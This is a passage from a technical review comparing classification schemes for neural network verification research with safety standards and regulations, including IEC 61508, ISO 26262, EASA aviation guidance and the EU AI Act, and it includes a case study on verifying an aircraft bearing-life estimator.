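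x1 = x1′, x2 ≤ x2′, N(x) > N(x′)

A label tells the verifier how the networks are related, so that it can reuse its results:

| Networks in the query | Label | Properties it can express |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | Local robustness, the ACAS Xu properties |
| Two copies of the same network | equal-to | Monotonicity, global robustness |
| Two with the same structure but different weights | isomorphic-to | Similar outputs after retraining or quantization |
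| Two with different structures | None | A small network imitates a large one |

The third row would also fit a network with a corrupted weight. Suppose a fault changes the first neuron's weight for x1 from 1 to 0.9. In the smaller box, this changes the first sum by at most 0.1 × 1.3, so a verifier can prove that the outputs of the original and faulty networks never differ by more than 0.13 there.

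Queries can also refer to values inside a network, which is useful for properties of an attention mechanism. Whoever writes a query must state which kind of numbers the verifier should use. Anyone who chooses real numbers explicitly accepts that rounding in the actual program may make the result wrong.

Queries still can't express some of Seshia and colleagues' classes. A query can test whether certain inputs exist but not how common they are, which rules out demographic parity and any other property that depends on probabilities. Tools also don't have to support every query the language allows. A verifier can declare that it supports only one network at a time, for example, so there may be no tool that can check a property written in the language.

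### Three papers in each scheme

Reluplex proves properties of networks, DeepXplore tests them, and LIME explains their decisions. The table shows where each scheme places these papers. Some placements apply a scheme's definitions to papers its authors did not classify. Taylor and colleagues' categories, for example, are older than all three papers.

| Scheme | Reluplex | DeepXplore | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
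| Zhang and Li | Safety | Test completeness | Interpretability |
| Taylor and colleagues | Formal methods | Automated testing | Visualization, at best |
| Liu and colleagues | Search and optimization | Excluded | Outside the scope |
| Huang and colleagues | Verification | Testing | Interpretability |
| Tambon and colleagues | Verification | Verification | Explainability |
| Seshia and colleagues | Input-output relations and robustness | Coverage | None |
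| *VNN-LIB 2.0* | Queries about one network | Queries about several networks, in part | None |

Only Zhang and Li's scheme places Reluplex under safety. Most of the others classify it as a proof method, a label that fits whether someone uses it for an aircraft system or an image classifier.

DeepXplore combines two ideas, which the last two rows separate. Its coverage score describes a set of tests, while its search for inputs on which several networks disagree examines the networks themselves. Someone could also state in VNN-LIB 2.0 that the networks never disagree in a given region, and try to prove it.

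LIME is missing from the last two rows because an explanation is not a property of a network, although the claim that an explanation is accurate can be one. Near (1, 0.5), LIME explains N with the formula 2·x2. In the smaller box, this formula differs from N's output by at most 0.1, with the largest difference at (0.7, 0.8), and a verifier could prove this bound. Hadad and colleagues similarly prove that a circuit matches a network, so their work would belong in both rows.

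### What the five themes have no place for

Fairness is missing mainly because Zhang and Li reviewed control software, such as aircraft controllers, which doesn't make decisions like who gets a loan. Leaving out monotonicity is harder to justify. Engineers might reasonably require that a car never brakes less because an obstacle is closer, and they could state this requirement without defining what an obstacle looks like.

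Zhang and Li have no separate theme for uncertainty estimates, though some of the papers they cover use them. They classify a method that uses uncertainty to detect adversarial examples as robustness research, and the flying robot that predicts its own failures as failure resilience. Tambon and colleagues' scheme has one category for both. It covers, among other things, whether a network's stated confidence is justified. For example, about 90 per cent of the decisions a network makes with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. A robustness proof doesn't establish this, because a robust network can still be confident in wrong decisions.

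The most important omission is probably a change in the distribution of inputs. Suppose N must accept every input within 0.6 of (1, 0.5), as in the section on testing. If inputs are spread evenly over this box, N wrongly rejects a twelfth of them. If conditions change so that x2 stays between −0.1 and 0.5, N wrongly rejects a sixth, although the network is the same and every input is still inside the box. No single input is erroneous, so this is not a robustness problem by Zhang and Li's definition.

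Other authors have not agreed on where to put such changes either. Seshia and colleagues treat them as broken assumptions about the input distribution and suggest writing those assumptions in a probabilistic programming language. Tambon and colleagues divide them between robustness and uncertainty. Huang and colleagues leave them to a chapter on future challenges.

Checks on the training process are also missing. Zhang and Li list six phases in developing a network: setting requirements, selecting data, choosing the network's structure, training, testing and acceptance. But none of their themes covers whether the developers selected suitable data or whether the training program works as intended. Seshia and colleagues have a class for the training program and cite work that used a theorem prover to find errors in machine learning software. Research on data corruption during training fits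 under failure resilience, but that theme is about tolerating hardware and software failures, not checking the data or the training program.

### Choosing a scheme for a purpose

Someone looking for a method should start with the property before looking at techniques. Seshia and colleagues' classes help state the property, and the form of the query narrows down which tools can check it. If the query concerns one network and one input, Liu and colleagues' list shows which kinds of algorithm apply, although it dates from 2020 and newer tools combine several of them. The five themes are more useful earlier, when an engineer is worried about something such as faulty memory but doesn't yet know what to prove.

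A scheme based on existing papers is of limited use for finding gaps. Zhang and Li, Borg and colleagues, and Tambon and colleagues all formed categories from the papers they had collected, so a subject that nobody had written about could not become a category. Their schemes can show that a subject is neglected, as with the 14 papers on direct certification, but not that it is absent. Combining Borg and colleagues' two lists helps a little, because it gives 35 pairs of a challenge and a solution, and any pair without papers is a possible gap, though many may be empty for good reason. A list of development phases is a better guide because it doesn't depend on what researchers chose to publish.

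A safety argument has to connect evidence about the network to a claim about the whole system, and here every scheme is incomplete. For a car that brakes automatically, the system-level claim is that it always keeps a safe distance. To support it, the manufacturer needs evidence of several kinds:

| Claim | Five themes | Seshia and colleagues | Tambon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an image don't hide an obstacle | Robustness | Robustness | Robustness |
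| A memory fault doesn't disable the brakes | Failure resilience | None | Excluded |
| The network signals when it can't interpret a scene | None | None | Uncertainty |
| The roads resemble those in the training data | None | Distributional assumptions | Robustness or uncertainty |
| The car stops in time once the network detects an obstacle | Safety of learned control | System-level | Verification |

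A manufacturer who used any one column as a checklist would leave at least one of these claims unchecked, which could cause the car to hit something.

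## What do safety standards ask for that the research leaves out?

The manufacturer of the braking car in the previous section had to support several claims before anyone could call the car safe. Safety standards turn that kind of reasoning into a procedure. They cover a product from the first list of hazards to the end of its use, so they include tasks that never arise for a researcher who studies a finished network.

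### Functional safety and safety cases

Functional safety concerns hazards that arise when electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions. The general standard is IEC 61508. Borg and colleagues explain that several industries have their own adaptations of it, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 identify the hazards, decide how much each safety function has to reduce the risk, and assign the function one of four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the highest allows less than one per 100 million hours. ISO 26262 uses levels A to D, which depend on how often the dangerous situation occurs, whether the driver could still control the car, and how badly people could get hurt.

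The failure rates in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out. A software mistake, by contrast, is in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever a particular input triggers it. Since tests can't practically show that such failures are rare enough, the standard prescribes how people must develop and check software. According to Zhang and Li, it highly recommends formal methods at the high safety integrity levels and does not recommend AI techniques.

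An error in what a network has learned is a software error, but the prescribed checks were designed for code that people write. ISO 26262 calls for code inspection and structural coverage, which a network can reach with very few tests. Aircraft software must also be traceable, meaning that each piece of code leads back to a requirement. Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a single weight, neuron or layer in a trained network doesn't implement any particular requirement.

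ISO 26262 also requires a safety case, which starts with a claim about the product, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. If the two-neuron network N applies a car's brakes, the claim might be that the car brakes whenever an obstacle is within 50 metres. The proof that N accepts everything in the smaller box supports this claim, but the manufacturer also needs sensor records showing that the readings stay in the box when an obstacle is that close. An assessor could then object that none of the records came from a snowy road.

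### How the 83 papers compare with IEC 61508

Zhang and Li checked how much the research they had reviewed could contribute to such an assessment. They took four phases of the software life cycle in IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software, and nine properties that the work in those phases should have. Their table lists the papers relevant to each property, which gives these counts:

| Property | Architecture design | Module testing | Integration with hardware | Software verification |
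|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| Completeness | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Freedom from intrinsic faults | 10 | – | – | – |
| Fault tolerance | 5 | – | – | – |
| Understandability | 31 | – | – | – |
| Verifiable and testable design | 2 | – | – | – |
| Defence against common-cause failure | 0 | – | – | – |
| Repeatability | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Precisely defined test configuration | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

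A dash means that the property isn't part of their comparison for that phase. Eight of the 19 remaining combinations have no papers. (For completeness in module testing, their text gives nine papers, one more than their table lists.)

They conclude that correctness, completeness, freedom from intrinsic faults and fault tolerance received the most attention. Understandability is missing from that list, although it has more papers than any other property. They don't explain the omission, but it is probably due to their low opinion of most interpretability papers.

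Zhang and Li say that test configurations were outside the scope of the papers they selected, so the empty cells for that topic show little about the field. The empty cell for common-cause failure is more worrying, because other papers in their sample rely on redundant networks.

The cells with papers in them are also easy to overrate. The only paper under correctness of the architecture design reports that networks could safely replace the table in an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but Bak and Tran later found near-collisions with networks of this kind. The three papers under repeatability are there because they generate tests automatically, but an automatic tool that makes random choices can produce different tests each time. Zhang and Li's mapping shows which properties researchers had worked on, but a product could still fail on every one of them.

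They made a shorter comparison with ISO/PAS 21448, a 2019 document for cars. It covers hazards that arise although nothing has malfunctioned, for instance when a camera misses a pedestrian in front of a low sun. They matched five of its recommended analyses with one theme each:

| Analysis in ISO/PAS 21448 | Theme |
|---|---|
| Events that trigger a hazard | Robustness |
| Sensor design and its known limitations | Failure resilience |
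| Environmental conditions and use cases | Test completeness |
| Boundary values | Safety of learned control |
| Algorithms and their decision paths | Interpretability |

Zhang and Li matched a sixth analysis, of the system's architecture, with all five themes. At least two of the pairs are doubtful. Failure resilience is an odd match for a document about systems that work as designed, since a camera that can't see into the sun hasn't failed. Boundary value analysis would fit better under test completeness, because it usually means choosing tests at the edges of the allowed ranges. Zhang and Li also point out that the document only covered cars in which a human driver remains responsible. The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022 and includes higher levels of automation.

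### Aviation rules in December 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on learned systems, in a series of concept papers, but its binding rules are unfinished. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03 in June, adding reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be far away or absent. The consultation ended on 12 August.

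EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not issued its responses by September. A second proposal, still to come, will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, regulators can set requirements for individual projects. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* sets requirements of this kind and calls the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

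EASA expects evidence that includes robustness testing, performance monitoring, configuration control, and checks on how developers collected and labelled their data, with a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Its framework treats robustness and interpretability (which it calls "explainability") as separate topics. It covers test completeness mainly by requiring representative data, and the safety of learned control as part of the aircraft's safety assessment.

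The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It isn't clear which explanations would satisfy this demand, since a pilot with a few seconds to react can't study a circuit or a list of input features.

It is also unclear what a manufacturer must do to meet each of EASA's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet name the tools and methods to use. NASA (2024) listed the evidence needed for learned components in aircraft but did not settle how much would be enough.

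An industry standard could supply some of these details. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint AI committee in 2019. Their standard will have two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. The presentation SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

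The 2025 draft of the standard's first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into use. Aviation has five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Manufacturers can't use the draft for levels A and B, which include the functions for which people most want strong evidence.

Cofer, who works at the aerospace manufacturer Collins Aerospace, outlined the committee's process in 2023. Developers first describe the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data are complete and representative of those conditions. They then check the trained network for three things:

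- generalization, which concerns inputs that lie between the training examples
- stability, which concerns small changes around the training examples
- robustness, which concerns inputs near the edge of the operating conditions

This process therefore uses "stability" for what verification researchers call local robustness, and a proof of local robustness doesn't cover what the committee calls robustness. Finally, developers check that the program on the aircraft's hardware keeps the properties of the trained network, which addresses the rounding problems described earlier.

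The draft treats faulty hardware as random failure, as is usual, and relies on existing standards for the safety of the whole aircraft. It excludes information security and human factors, on which separate reports are in preparation. The first issue therefore doesn't cover people who would attack a network or people who would have to understand it, although they motivate much of the research on robustness and interpretability.

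### Standards for cars and for AI in general

ISO/PAS 8800, published for carmakers in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers dangerous vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, development mistakes or random hardware errors. This includes robustness, failure resilience, testing and the safety of the vehicle as a whole. The main evidence is an assurance argument, much like a safety case, which has to cover the network, the data and the monitoring of cars on the road. Proofs and tests can both support the argument, but the document doesn't set a certified accuracy or coverage score that would be sufficient.

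ISO/IEC 24029 is closest to the research in this field because it deals only with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. It covers whether the output stays stable when the input changes, how sensitive the output is, which inputs matter, and which states a system can reach. Proofs are exactly the kind of evidence it covers. But it doesn't set a threshold for passing, so the user still has to decide how large a change the network must tolerate.

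The general counterpart of ISO/PAS 8800 began as ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for the second, but engineers can still identify the properties that matter and ways to achieve them. For the third, they can't, and most safety functions couldn't use it. The report discusses transparency, changing environments, adversarial inputs and hardware problems, and suggests supervising a network with a simpler component. ISO and IEC have been developing TS 22440 to turn this guidance into requirements, with further parts for guidance and examples. This approach draws on most of the five themes, but besides evidence about the network itself, it allows a design that limits the harm the network can do.

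### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

Unlike researchers, the article uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup systems as one way to achieve it. This is mostly what Zhang and Li call failure resilience. The article puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, together with attempts to tamper with the training data. A manufacturer who offered a proof of local robustness as evidence of "robustness" could therefore be addressing the wrong part of the article. Interpretability belongs to Article 13, which requires that users be able to interpret a system's output.

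Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require proofs or set numerical limits. Companies that follow the official European standards for the Act are presumed to comply, so what compliance involves in practice depends largely on what those standards contain.

The duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

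Even then, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft. Under Article 108, the EU must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to that obligation. The Act treats cars similarly.

### An estimator of bearing life

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal proof on a realistic product in ForMuLA, a study published in April 2023. The product is a deep network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Ground crews would use the estimate to plan maintenance, so an error wouldn't immediately endanger a flight.

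The network reads several condition indicators, which are measurements of wear, over a period of time. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, describe how the Collins team turned the engineers' requirements into properties that a verifier can check. One of them is stability. If f(x) is the estimated life for the measurements x, a small change in the measurements may change the estimate only a little:

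If ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

For example, engineers might allow the estimate to move by at most ten hours when sensor noise shifts the measurements by a few per cent. Another property is monotonicity, meaning that more wear should not lengthen the estimated life. It concerns the whole sequence of an indicator's values over time, because it is hard to tell from one reading whether a bearing is getting worse.

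Both requirements should hold for every possible input, but Kirov and colleagues couldn't verify that efficiently, so they checked the properties around each point of the test data. They computed bounds on the network's output, which can prove that a property holds near that point, and ran simulations to look for a counterexample. They leave to future work the question of how well these local results indicate that the requirements hold for all inputs.

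According to EASA, the study showed that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives. There is a precedent in ordinary aircraft software, where a supplement called DO-333 has let developers replace some tests with proofs since 2011. The proof method must be sound, which would rule out the statistical answers that some verification tools give.

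The proofs don't show whether the estimator's estimates are accurate. For example, a network that output "500 hours" for every bearing would be stable and would never give a worn bearing a longer life than a new one. Only data from real bearings can show that the estimates are accurate, and the ForMuLA team used statistical methods to assess the quality of the data. EASA also concluded that the tools need to handle larger networks and more inputs. The study was a research project, so it doesn't show that EASA would approve the estimator.

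Kirov and Rollini (2024) released the estimator as a public test problem in *Benchmark*, and Ladner and colleagues include it in the 2026 verification competition.

Cofer reports that Collins engineers used the verifier Marabou to check a network that Boeing had trained to avoid other aircraft. They found that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

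Cofer suggested starting approvals in two areas. For functions with minor consequences, regulators could treat the network as a black box and rely on tests. For more critical functions, they could accept small networks with a few numerical inputs, because developers may be able to prove the absence of unintended behaviour or test the inputs very densely. Cofer thought the second approach could work even at level A, but the committee's draft stops at level C. Networks that process camera images remain too complex for either proofs or dense tests.

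### Which gaps have closed since 2019?

Test configurations have improved the most. In the 2026 competition, the organisers checked every counterexample with exact software versions, including ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and Python 3.12, on a specified type of processor. They also published their evaluation platform so others can repeat the tests. Ladner and colleagues warn that borderline counterexamples may still give a different result elsewhere. This matters for products, which rarely run on the same hardware as the competition. EASA's call for configuration control now makes this part of certification too.

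Verification tools have become more repeatable for the same reason. Repeatability has improved less for measures of test coverage, since the score of a recent criterion still depended on the order of the tests.

Zhang and Li's table lists only four papers on integration with hardware, and they complained that few people tested the specialised chips that run networks. Later studies have injected faults into the instructions and circuits of graphics processors, and companies that train large models have published data on defective processors. Carmakers and aircraft makers can use these methods, but the failure rates come from data centres and may not apply to a chip in a hot engine bay or at high altitude.

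Protection against common-cause failure has advanced mainly through system design. In a flight demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network and a conventional backup each plan a route around an intruder, and a monitor chooses between them. The backup doesn't share the network's learned mistakes, but a wrong position report for the intruder could still cause both to plan a bad route. Engineers have no general way to measure how likely two networks are to make the same mistake, which they need to know before claiming credit for redundancy in a safety case.

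Making sure that the requirements are complete is as hard as it was in 2019. The aviation committee now asks developers to define the operating conditions and show that the data represent them. This gives an assessor something specific to examine, but neither step reveals conditions that nobody thought of.
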